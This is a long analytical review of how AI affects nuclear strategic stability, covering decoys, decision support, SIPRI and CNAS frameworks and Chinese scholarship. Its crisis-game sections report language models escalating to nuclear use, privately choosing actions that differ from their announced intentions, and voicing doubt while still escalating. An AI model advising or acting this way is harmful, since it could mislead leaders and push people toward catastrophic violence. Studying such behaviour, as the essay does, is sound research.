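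Lin (2025) explains the reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. Some of the data will be wrong because a sensor failed or an enemy planted it. The attacker therefore needs a theory of which data to trust, but cannot derive that theory entirely from the data. The number of possible explanations also grows very quickly with the number of contacts. If each of 20 contacts could be either a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Geist used results from theoretical computer science to argue that an attacker cannot rely on faster computers to solve this kind of problem in time.

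Lin points out that these results apply to the worst case. An attacker might never face the worst case, and an approximate answer may be good enough and much easier to compute. This is a serious limit on the argument, because software often performs well on problems that are intractable in theory. But a disarming strike leaves little room for approximation, and an intelligent enemy will try to make the attacker's problem as hard as possible.

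Geist's argument about countermeasures is stronger. A state that sees its forces becoming easier to find will try to counter this. It knows its own launchers and submarines better than any rival does, so it can test how well it hides them, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. Geist calls the tools for hiding forces "fog-of-war machines." Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes them as deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce decoy radio transmissions, with hundreds of cheap transmitters for each real one.

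Deception also has drawbacks. A state may keep its best tricks secret in peacetime so that rivals cannot study them, which makes an attacker less confident but also leaves the defender unsure whether the tricks will work. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that governments will necessarily rely on hiding without also building more weapons. AI could help nuclear forces survive and still make a crisis harder to understand, and fake signals could make the crisis worse if a rival mistook them for real preparations to attack.

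Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's position with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who thought the prospect of superintelligence could create an opportunity for a disarming strike. The two positions concern different levels of technology. Geist's point about unreliable data would also apply to a superintelligence, but nobody knows how well today's decoys would fool one.

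### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Charles Glaser, a political scientist at MIT, introduced the journal articles by Fetter and Sankaran, Stefanick and others. The project responded to research suggesting that damage limitation was becoming more feasible, according to *The End of MAD* (2025), the MIT Security Studies Program's announcement for a conference on the articles. Damage limitation means destroying or intercepting enough of an enemy's nuclear weapons to reduce the harm from its retaliation. A major power that could do this well would escape mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can devastate the other even after being attacked. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD*, concluded that American prospects for damage limitation were "poor and declining."

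This judgment covers the United States and its major rivals, and takes missile defense and attacks on command systems into account. It has little bearing on whether India could find Pakistan's launchers. Chernavskikh and Palayer also expect advanced nuclear powers to keep survivable forces, but they cite Glaser's article for this view, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

The best reason to doubt the recent technical articles is historical. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the United States had considerable success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and most analysts underestimated it. Russian and Chinese submarines are quieter now, which weakens the comparison with the present. But the earlier success was largely secret, and the recent articles rely on public information, so they could be right about the physics and still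 miss a capability that a government has kept hidden.

More recent evidence comes from conventional forces. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radars, which shows that a country without nuclear weapons can damage a nuclear power's strategic forces. But the locations of those bases and radars were already known. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) treats the survival of American mobile launchers in a war with China as an open question. Those launchers carry conventional missiles, and an attacker in a long conventional war can learn from failed attacks, whereas a nuclear first strike has to succeed the first time.

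Horowitz considers it unclear whether AI will undermine nuclear forces on land or at sea. He stresses the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it, and the very large number of sensors needed to monitor even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints. He warns that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expected. AI has already done so, since the average respondent to a 2017 survey he cites thought it would need about 45 years to do mathematical research, and it took less than 10. Finding submarines and launchers also depends on better batteries, underwater communications and faster weapons, where there is much less sign of a similar leap.

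## 2023 to 2026: language models and the turn to decision support

Until about 2023, the frameworks dealt mostly with weapons, sensors and automated launch, and SIPRI's 2020 lists left out software that advises commanders. Language models then let anyone try out an AI adviser, while several governments promised that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to always keep a human "in the loop" for their use (CNAS 2024).

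Such a promise does not cover the information that reaches the human. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, interviewed 32 experts for its report, NTI (2025). The report raises the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient if new technology makes that information unreliable. John Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI throughout NC3 could give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

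Nuclear forces are also more likely to adopt AI for tasks far removed from the launch decision. *Left of Launch*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, names four priority areas: security, intelligence and warning, modeling and data analysis, and maintenance. A mistake in intelligence or warning could still influence a leader's decision hours later.

### Practical limits on AI in nuclear forces

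In SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Vladislav Chernavskikh distinguishes the rule-based AI that nuclear forces have used for decades from machine learning, which now attracts attention. Rule-based programs are fast and predictable, but developers write the rules and must keep updating them for new situations. Missile warning systems use such rules to recognize a launch and estimate its path, then pass the result to human operators to check. Machine learning is more flexible but harder to predict.

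Developers can adapt foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to a special purpose with much less data than the original training took. They could therefore adapt a general-purpose model to give military advice fairly cheaply, and a rival might have no way of noticing.

Chernavskikh lists several obstacles that may slow adoption: unreliable output, vulnerability to cyberattack, a shortage of good data, inadequate hardware and a weak national technical base. The last two are presumably much smaller obstacles for the United States and China than for Pakistan or North Korea.

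SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a specialized system, which may push developers toward language models. But although a language model is trained on more text about nuclear crises, that text describes the same few real cases.

All nine nuclear-armed states have shown interest in advanced military AI, but most of what they do with it in their nuclear forces is secret. Chernavskikh therefore looked for clues in other military programs. India plans 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, an American intelligence agency plans to spend heavily on labeling satellite images to train software, and Russia is reportedly developing AI for its S-500 air defense system. These programs suggest what governments want from AI but are weak evidence about nuclear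 command.

### Why SIPRI looked outside nuclear forces

Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer turned from adoption to escalation in SIPRI's June 2025 paper. They identify three areas where military AI could make nuclear escalation more likely: NC3, nuclear delivery systems such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo, and non-nuclear military uses. They focus on the third, which they consider underexplored.

Their main reason is that nuclear and non-nuclear systems are entangled. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not stop a state from mistaking an AI-enabled cyberattack on an early-warning satellite for an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

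Russia has already changed its nuclear doctrine in response to conventional threats. The 2024 version puts more emphasis on attacks from the air and space as grounds for nuclear use, and explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect this change to Ukrainian drone attacks, some of which used AI. The revision is better evidence of Russia's fear of drones than of its fear of AI, because a drone can hit an air base without AI.

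### Describing, predicting and recommending

Chernavskikh and Palayer divide decision-support systems by function. A single system can perform more than one.

| Function | What the software does | How it might contribute to escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Organizes data to show what is happening | Its layout or wording makes an event look more threatening |
| Predictive | Finds patterns and forecasts events | It infers an enemy's intentions from ambiguous actions |
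| Prescriptive | Recommends courses of action | It leaves out important context, and a hurried commander accepts its advice |

Suppose satellites detect a rival's missile launchers leaving their bases. A descriptive system might label this "dispersal" or "attack preparations," a predictive system might estimate a 40 percent chance of an attack within a day, and a prescriptive system might recommend raising the alert level. A commander can reject the recommendation and still believe the label and the forecast. Descriptive software may be the hardest of the three to guard against because its output doesn't look like advice.

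The forecast supplies p, the perceived chance of attack, in Ellsberg's first-strike calculation. A mistaken forecast, like a false alarm, is therefore more dangerous when the government using it already doubts its ability to retaliate.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI to predict physical events, such as where a missile will land, much better than intentions or resolve. They also argue that AI cannot yet exercise doubt or recognize the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons. This second claim now seems too simple, because current models readily express doubt and can explain the taboo. Crisis games provide some evidence on whether doubt makes the models' advice more cautious.

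### Alert posture and launch authority

The harm a bad assessment can do depends partly on how quickly a country can launch. Russia and the United States can fire some nuclear weapons within minutes, but France does not plan to launch on warning, and China and India normally store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Chernavskikh and Palayer reason that these three countries would take longer to launch, which would reduce the danger from an AI-induced mistake. China may not keep this advantage. According to Su and colleagues, the United States has cited China's new missile silos as evidence that China may be moving toward launch on warning.

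Distance also matters because it limits how long leaders have to decide. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to add AI that speeds up its response. Software might identify a missile sooner, but neither a human nor a machine can give a leader much useful advice in 45 seconds. Forces that could survive the strike would help more, because Pakistan could then wait to find out whether the missile was nuclear before responding.

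Countries also differ in who can order a nuclear attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that one leader holds this authority in France, Russia and the United States, while China may require the approval of a collective body. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, however, states that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds it.

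Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring several layers of human authorization before any nuclear use, cross-checking information from different systems, and training operators to challenge AI recommendations. As with multiple warning systems, the layers of authorization help only if they don't share a weakness, such as reliance on the same AI-written summary. SIPRI later held a workshop in Stockholm where diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, discussed three scenarios involving AI and nuclear escalation.

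### CNAS on three nuclear rivals

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, groups the risks into NC3, the structure of the nuclear balance, and the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks. The grouping resembles SIPRI's, but it has a category for submarine tracking and other threats to second-strike forces instead of one for nuclear delivery systems.

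The report's more useful contribution is a set of three factors that determine how risky a particular use is: the role of humans, how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favors offense or defense. For example, software that summarizes warning data is fairly safe if analysts still examine the data themselves and leaders have other sources, but much more dangerous if it replaces the analysts and everyone above them relies on it. The three factors are an improvement on a fixed list of stabilizing and destabilizing uses, although weighing them against each other still takes judgment.

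This report concentrates on nuclear weapons and covers Russia as well as China, unlike CNAS's earlier reports of 2021 and 2023. Stokes and colleagues argue that China's nuclear buildup has turned a two-sided nuclear order into a more volatile three-sided one, just as the United States, Russia and China are all modernizing their arsenals and bringing AI into their militaries. They expect diplomacy to be difficult because the United States has poor relations with both rivals, and because China and Russia increasingly coordinate.

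The three countries start from different positions. The table draws on SIPRI's two 2025 papers and on a commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani (2025) for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in 2025 | About 3,700 | About 4,300 | About 600 |
| Readiness | Some weapons can launch within minutes | Some weapons can launch within minutes | Stores warheads separately in peacetime, but may be moving toward launch on warning |
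| Who can order nuclear use | The president alone | The president alone | Disputed: a collective body or one leader |
| Position on human control | Formal pledge in 2022 | No pledge among those SIPRI cites, though Russian experts favor human control | Joint statement with the United States in 2024 |

The risk of AI errors in early warning would be most urgent for the United States and Russia, while better AI tracking of nuclear weapons would worry China most, because it has fewer of them.

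CNAS's advice on human control has also become more demanding. In 2021, Scharre and Horowitz asked nuclear powers to promise human control of launch decisions. The 2025 report calls for specific criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes, which would include warning and intelligence. It also urges the United States to invest in AI that makes its cyber and space systems more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to attack them. But Beijing may not believe that this investment is defensive.

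### The first crisis games with language models

Simulated crises come closest to direct evidence about AI advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models act as the governments of fictional countries. The researchers scored each action by severity, so a nuclear strike counted far more than a threat.

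Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford political scientist who worked on the study, discusses the games in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat in crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine or a Chinese threat to Taiwan. Almost all the models tended to escalate, in some cases to nuclear weapons. All five are now several generations old, and GPT-4-Base lacked the safety training of the public version, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

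Chernavskikh and Palayer cite this study for the finding that models often chose more escalatory options than people did. That comparison comes from a different 2024 study, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through the same US-China crisis scenario. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices also depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario and little on differences between opponents.

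### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The models acted as leaders of two nuclear superpowers in seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, and fear of a first strike.

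On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number to measure escalation but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

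Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how many times each model reached a given level, calculated from Payne's percentages.

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

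Nuclear signaling means alerts, threats and demonstrations without using a weapon. Both sides signaled in 95 percent of games, a figure easily mistaken for the rate of nuclear use. Models reached the level of tactical nuclear use 32 times. Because each game had two sides, at least one side reached that level in at least 16 of the 21 games. This may somewhat overstate actual use, because the count includes models that skipped tactical use and went straight to threatening a strategic strike.

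All-out nuclear war was rare and mostly accidental. Gemini chose it once. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the accident rule escalated the model's less extreme choices, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, to all-out war.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included both threats and attacks.

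The largest difference was between appearances with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Claude reached the tactical level in 12 appearances and GPT-5.2 in nine, a gap small enough to be chance, so the games are poor evidence about which model is more likely to use nuclear weapons.

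The design may also have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and conceding made losing more likely. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and told the rising power in one scenario that its opportunity might not come again. A model that followed these instructions was partly playing a role. No humans played the same games, so whether people would have escalated less is unknown.

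### From player to adviser

A model that plays a president has a different job from one that advises a president. The games mostly test how models choose actions, which is closest to prescriptive support, and they leave out the human who might reject a bad recommendation. They can reveal weaknesses that an AI adviser might share, but they cannot show how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war.

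Payne's games provide better evidence about prediction, because the models had to forecast each move. In games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs up to 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Forecasts were less accurate when an opponent's behavior changed. In one game, Claude was close to winning with two turns left and noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. This supports Chernavskikh and Palayer's doubts about predicting intentions, because GPT-5.2's past restraint was least useful as a guide when it was about to lose.

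The models sometimes escalated despite expressing doubts in writing. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. All three models also treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold but still crossed it. A commander might trust a model more because it expresses uncertainty, even if that uncertainty doesn't affect its recommendation.

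Framing is probably the most important problem for a model used as a real adviser. In the games that War on the Rocks described, models looked for ways out of a crisis until the designers changed one side's goal. Payne found a similar shift with deadlines. An officer who tells a model that the president has ten minutes to decide may get different advice from one who asks an open question about the same facts. Tests that use only calm, open-ended scenarios would not reveal this difference.

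The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, used GPT-5.1 to simulate a US-China nuclear crisis under different American nuclear postures, running each scenario 100 times with varied assumptions about factors such as alliance unity and appetite for risk. This can show how sensitive the simulated crisis is to those assumptions, but the runs are not independent because they all come from one model. An error in how that model represents Chinese leaders could affect every run, and more runs would not correct it.

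Skeptics doubt that leaders would listen to such a model. AI Frontiers cites a survey in which only 3 percent of Americans thought people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time," and argues that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share decisions. This is a reasonable argument that leaders would not hand the launch decision to a machine, but it is weaker for descriptive and predictive systems, because a leader may never learn that software selected the images or estimated the odds in a briefing.

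### How AI advice might slow a crisis

Su and colleagues accept the familiar argument that earlier warning could give leaders more time. Participants at a February 2025 roundtable, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), were less concerned about uses where humans have time to check the output. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) goes further and recommends using AI to strengthen human oversight.

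An AI adviser built for this purpose would look for reasons to doubt an alarm. It could compare readings from independent sensors, list innocent explanations for a rival's move, and point out what nobody has confirmed. It could prompt every officer on duty to ask, as Petrov did in 1983, whether a real attack would look like this. It could also estimate how many weapons would survive if the warning were real, which might convince a leader that they could wait and still retaliate.

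GPT-5.2's behavior without deadlines gives this idea a little support. Payne considers the model's restraint a failure, because opponents exploited it and the model lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. But a real government might much prefer losing some territory to fighting a nuclear war, so an adviser that loses such a game is not necessarily a bad one. However, a rival who knew about the adviser's restraint could take advantage of it.

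The best evidence against the idea is that GPT-5.2 was least cautious under deadlines, and a cautious adviser is most valuable when a warning leaves only minutes. AI advice therefore looks more promising in a crisis that lasts days, where people can question it, than in the minutes after a missile warning. For the idea to work, leaders would also have to use any time they gained to think. If they planned on having that time, they might use it to prepare a faster launch.

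Even supporters of a role for AI tend to want a limited one. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes Shanahan, who acknowledges that experts see stabilizing effects in some contexts but thinks the risks are greater if AI speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks.

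### AI in nuclear command in late 2026

Known uses of AI in nuclear forces remain modest. The United States is modernizing its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing US warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. Advanced AI could change how those systems process, verify and present information.

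Maintenance is the clearest example of current official interest. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wanted a single AI interface for its Minuteman III maintenance data, which is spread across about 60 disconnected systems. The missiles may have to stay in service until they are 66 or even 80 years old. A mistake in maintenance could leave a missile out of order, but it is unlikely to make anyone believe that an attack has begun.

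Official policy barely covers uses of AI between maintenance and launch. Mennesson and Harjani found that neither the American nor the Chinese AI plan of 2025 mentioned NC3. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contained the American human-in-the-loop pledge, but the Trump administration chose not to conduct a review of its own, so it is harder to tell how firmly the United States still holds to that pledge.

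SIPRI counts just over half of the nuclear-armed states as having explicitly promised human control over nuclear use, citing documents that cover the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan. But governments have not agreed on what human control means or which steps before a launch it covers. A state could keep its promise while letting AI choose which warnings and options its leader sees.

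Researchers and officials are now trying to fill this gap. Cortino (2026), in *IST at STRATCOM*, reports that the Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit, discussed its early findings on AI in NC3 with practitioners at a symposium held by the US command responsible for nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for international agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments would first need a way to judge proposed systems, but the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable found no established metrics for doing so.

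Conventional forces appear to be adopting AI faster. If reports that American forces used Claude in the Iran war are accurate, a frontier model has already helped a nuclear power fight a conventional war. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so that war did not test the situation that worried Chernavskikh and Palayer, where both sides use such systems and have nuclear forces to protect.

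## Chinese scholars' assessments, 2019 to 2026

Chinese experts attended SIPRI's workshops, and American authors often describe what they think Beijing fears. Chinese scholars have also published their own assessments, mostly in Chinese-language journals. These assessments cover many of the same applications as the RAND, SIPRI and CNAS studies, but from the viewpoint of a country with a smaller nuclear force than its main rival. Some of the scholars also use "strategic stability" in a much wider sense.

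### Two meanings of strategic stability

A Chinese technical expert writing in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* divides Chinese scholars into two schools. The holistic school, which includes Men Honghua of Tongji University, uses "strategic stability" to mean stability in the whole relationship between states, with nuclear weapons as only one factor. This school is widely influential among academics and diplomats, which may be why Chinese participants often bring general political topics into nuclear talks.

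The narrower school defines strategic stability as low incentives to launch a nuclear attack or enter an arms race, which is close to the American idea and to SIPRI's definition. This school includes the Brookings writer and military scholars such as Lu Yin. Its members have less academic influence but do much of the work on nuclear strategy.

The wider meaning has official support. In a June 2016 joint statement, China and Russia criticized treating strategic stability as a purely military matter concerning nuclear weapons and called for a more comprehensive view.

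The definition of stability can change how a study judges an application of AI. Suppose China used AI to make its factories more productive and so narrowed its economic gap with the United States. This would have no direct effect on stability under the narrow definition. Under the wide one, it might be stabilizing if an even balance of power keeps the peace, or destabilizing if a rising power tends to clash with an established one.

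### A small nuclear force facing missile defense

For years after acquiring long-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s, China kept very few and protected them partly by hiding how many it had. An attacker that did not know the number could not be sure of destroying them all. As American sensors improved, China turned to mobile launchers and submarines. The United States then improved its ability to detect Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and began trying to track mobile missiles from space. The Brookings writer describes these efforts as damage limitation.

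Chinese experts worry most about missile defense. They reason that an American first strike would leave China so few missiles that a small number of interceptors could stop the rest. A hypothetical example shows how AI could add to this threat by making the first strike more effective. Suppose China has 100 missiles, an American strike destroys 90, and the United States has 20 interceptors that each have a 50 percent chance of stopping a missile. With two interceptors for each of the 10 surviving missiles, an average of 2.5 get through. If AI tracking raises the number destroyed to 95, there are four interceptors for each of the five survivors, and the average falls to about 0.3, an eighth as many.

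By the same arithmetic, China has a reason to build more missiles. If it had 200 and lost 90 percent, 20 would survive. Each would face one interceptor, and 10 would get through, four times as many as with 100 missiles. Real interceptors would also have to tell warheads from decoys, which would help China in every case.

The United States long maintained that its homeland defenses were not directed at China. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese international relations scholar writing for Brookings, argues that the Trump administration's planned Golden Dome system is the first that the United States has openly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. Guo adds that, from a Chinese perspective, this amounts to publicly abandoning strategic stability.

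### Cai Cuihong's five pathways

Cai Cuihong uses the wide definition in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, published in SIPRI's 2019 volume on East Asia. Cai argues that the nuclear balance of the Cold War has been replaced by "complex strategic stability", which involves more countries and includes conventional forces, cyberspace, economic ties and diplomacy.

Cai thinks AI can influence this kind of stability because the distribution of power among states can change, governments tend to look for security in technology, and stability now depends on much more than nuclear weapons. She then describes five pathways.

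| Pathway | How AI could weaken stability | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Better tracking exposes missiles, or a flawed or hacked system triggers a launch | More reliable warning, and more trust because each side can see what the other is doing |
| Conventional forces | Armies without AI cannot compete and turn to asymmetric warfare | Both sides understand the battlefield better |
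| National strength | The leading country takes most of the gains | Other countries catch up faster than in earlier industrial revolutions |
| Behavior in a crisis | Conventional and nuclear war become harder to tell apart, force seems cheaper, and rivals misread intentions | Cai considers the effect harmful |
| Anxiety | Fear of falling behind leads countries to pursue advantage at the expense of stability | Cai considers the effect harmful |

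National strength has no equivalent in the RAND or SIPRI schemes. Cai writes that China was still an agricultural society, decades or even centuries behind, when Britain launched the First Opium War in 1839, whereas developing countries can now match advances such as smartphones and driverless cars within a year or two. She expects this faster catch-up to produce a multipolar world, which she considers more stable. Her conclusion is based more on her definition of stability than on evidence about how wars start.

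The anxiety pathway also includes more than the fear of a first strike that Geist and Lohn described. Countries worry that others will write the rules for AI before they can, and that they will lose diplomatic influence without advanced AI. If so, talks on governing AI could become part of the rivalry.

Cai's suggestion that deep learning could clarify a nuclear rival's intentions looks doubtful. In her account, the more advanced side could then judge how likely and how destructive retaliation would be, and so make threats more freely. But whether a government would retaliate may depend on a decision its leaders have not yet made, and SIPRI's researchers expect AI to predict intentions poorly.

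Cai concludes that AI's effect on stability may be negative in most cases. She criticizes the United States for a Cold War mentality and for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but doesn't put all the blame on Washington. She writes that many Chinese experts instinctively see any American action that might hurt China as containment, while Americans often see Chinese military modernization as a bid for dominance. If both sides believe conflict is inevitable, they may bring it about.

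She agrees with Western studies partly because she shares sources with them. She took her table of nuclear applications from talks by Nishida Michiru and Petr Topychkanov at SIPRI's Beijing workshop and from the discussion that followed. Her warning that AI could upset nuclear deterrence by 2040 comes from Geist and Lohn.

Other contributors to the volume, part of Boulanin and colleagues' project, came from across East Asia, Russia and the United States. Lora Saalman, its editor, found a common view that AI could help weaker states make up for their weakness. East Asian experts thought machines that decide by objective criteria might avoid human error and respond faster. A country that feared a disarming strike and doubted its own officers' speed could use AI to supplement or even replace older systems. Most American authors viewed automation less favorably. Saalman also noted that countries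 in the region, including China with its DF-ZF hypersonic glider, increasingly left unclear whether a weapon would carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. This ambiguity adds to entanglement.

### Two reviews of Chinese military writing

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examines 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defense engineers and academics at leading universities. CSET's researchers chose these authors because official plans are a poor guide to what a military is developing. To look for wider patterns, they used one framework to assess all the arguments about military capabilities and strategic stability.

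The Chinese authors expected AI to undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. They argued most often that it would make miscalculation or escalation more likely, or retaliation harder. Yet they were optimistic about China's own use of machine learning to track and strike targets, so they saw some applications as both opportunities and threats.

The Chinese scholars were particularly worried about three American technologies: an AI-enabled anti-ship missile, software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks, and software for training and decision support. They feared that these could overwhelm air defenses, expose command systems or leave China less time to respond to an imminent attack. The anti-ship missile threatens China's fleet much more directly than it threatens China's nuclear missiles, so part of the fear is about losing a conventional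 war. Attacks on command systems are more relevant to nuclear stability.

CSET also found that the authors tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this to the "missile gap," the mistaken American belief during the Cold War that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The finding supports Geist and Lohn's argument about mistaken beliefs better than Russia's Status-6 torpedo does, because the belief here is about AI itself. But it doesn't show that the Chinese government changed its nuclear posture as a result.

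CSET recommends that Washington avoid an arms race and preserve the American lead by restricting the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced chips. These goals conflict, because the Chinese authors often cited the American lead as a reason for China to speed up its own programs.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022. Chinese writers used the United States as a benchmark and a model, and its successes made them anxious. Their interest grew rapidly after the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy in 2014 and AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because it might not have time to do so during a war.

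The study's articles came from a database search for titles containing the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military," which probably favored articles by enthusiasts. Two skeptics, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder," but few others did. Officers and engineers who want more money for their programs also have a reason to emphasize American progress. Both reviews drew on openly published articles, which can show what Chinese specialists discuss but not what the military has decided in secret.

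### The dispute over China's ability to retaliate

Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan translated passages from dozens of Chinese publications for the European Leadership Network. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), they found that Chinese experts disagreed about whether AI threatens nuclear deterrence at all.

The pessimists argue that AI could let one country locate and destroy another's missiles with conventional weapons, replacing mutual vulnerability with "unilateral assured destruction," in which only one side can devastate the other. According to one passage, a country might want this ability as a bargaining chip even if it never planned to attack. This concern reflects China's history. According to the Brookings writer, Chinese leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in the 1950s largely to counter US nuclear threats. An American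 advantage could therefore harm China in a dispute over Taiwan, for example, even if neither side fired a missile.

The skeptics reply that AI cannot fundamentally change whether Chinese, Russian or US nuclear weapons survive an attack and get through missile defenses. Each country would still expect unacceptable retaliation, so none would have a reason to strike first. The skeptics expect AI to matter much more in conventional war.

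Su and Yuan report general confidence that strategic stability can survive, because nuclear powers harden, hide and duplicate their forces. This is more optimistic than CSET's finding, but the two do not necessarily conflict, because CSET reviewed writing on future weapons in general, while Su and Yuan focused on command systems and nuclear forces. They also did not count how many authors held each view, so their bibliography shows that there are skeptics, but not whether they are a majority.

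A 2025 survey by Alex Lewis Richter for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found similar disagreements over particular applications.

| Application | Why some Chinese experts see a threat | Counterarguments in Chinese writing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking submarines | Cheap underwater drones could watch chokepoints and follow submarines | Nobody could deploy enough drones to cover the necessary area |
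| Drone swarms | They could get through air defenses and hit missiles, command posts and warning systems | Conventional drones have limited range and cannot destroy hardened silos, and mountains and caves hide mobile launchers |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Software could find flaws in nuclear systems and rewrite itself to avoid detection | AI could also find intruders and flaws on the defender's side |

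The argument about drones depends on the target. Silos are hard to damage with small conventional warheads, but Ukraine's strikes on Russian early-warning radars show that other parts of a nuclear force are more exposed. The skeptics doubt that drones could track submarines widely, for reasons similar to Stefanick's. But China has only six missile submarines to America's 14, and one Beijing scholar considers China's inferior to those of every other nuclear power. A tracking system that could not disarm the United States might therefore still worry China.

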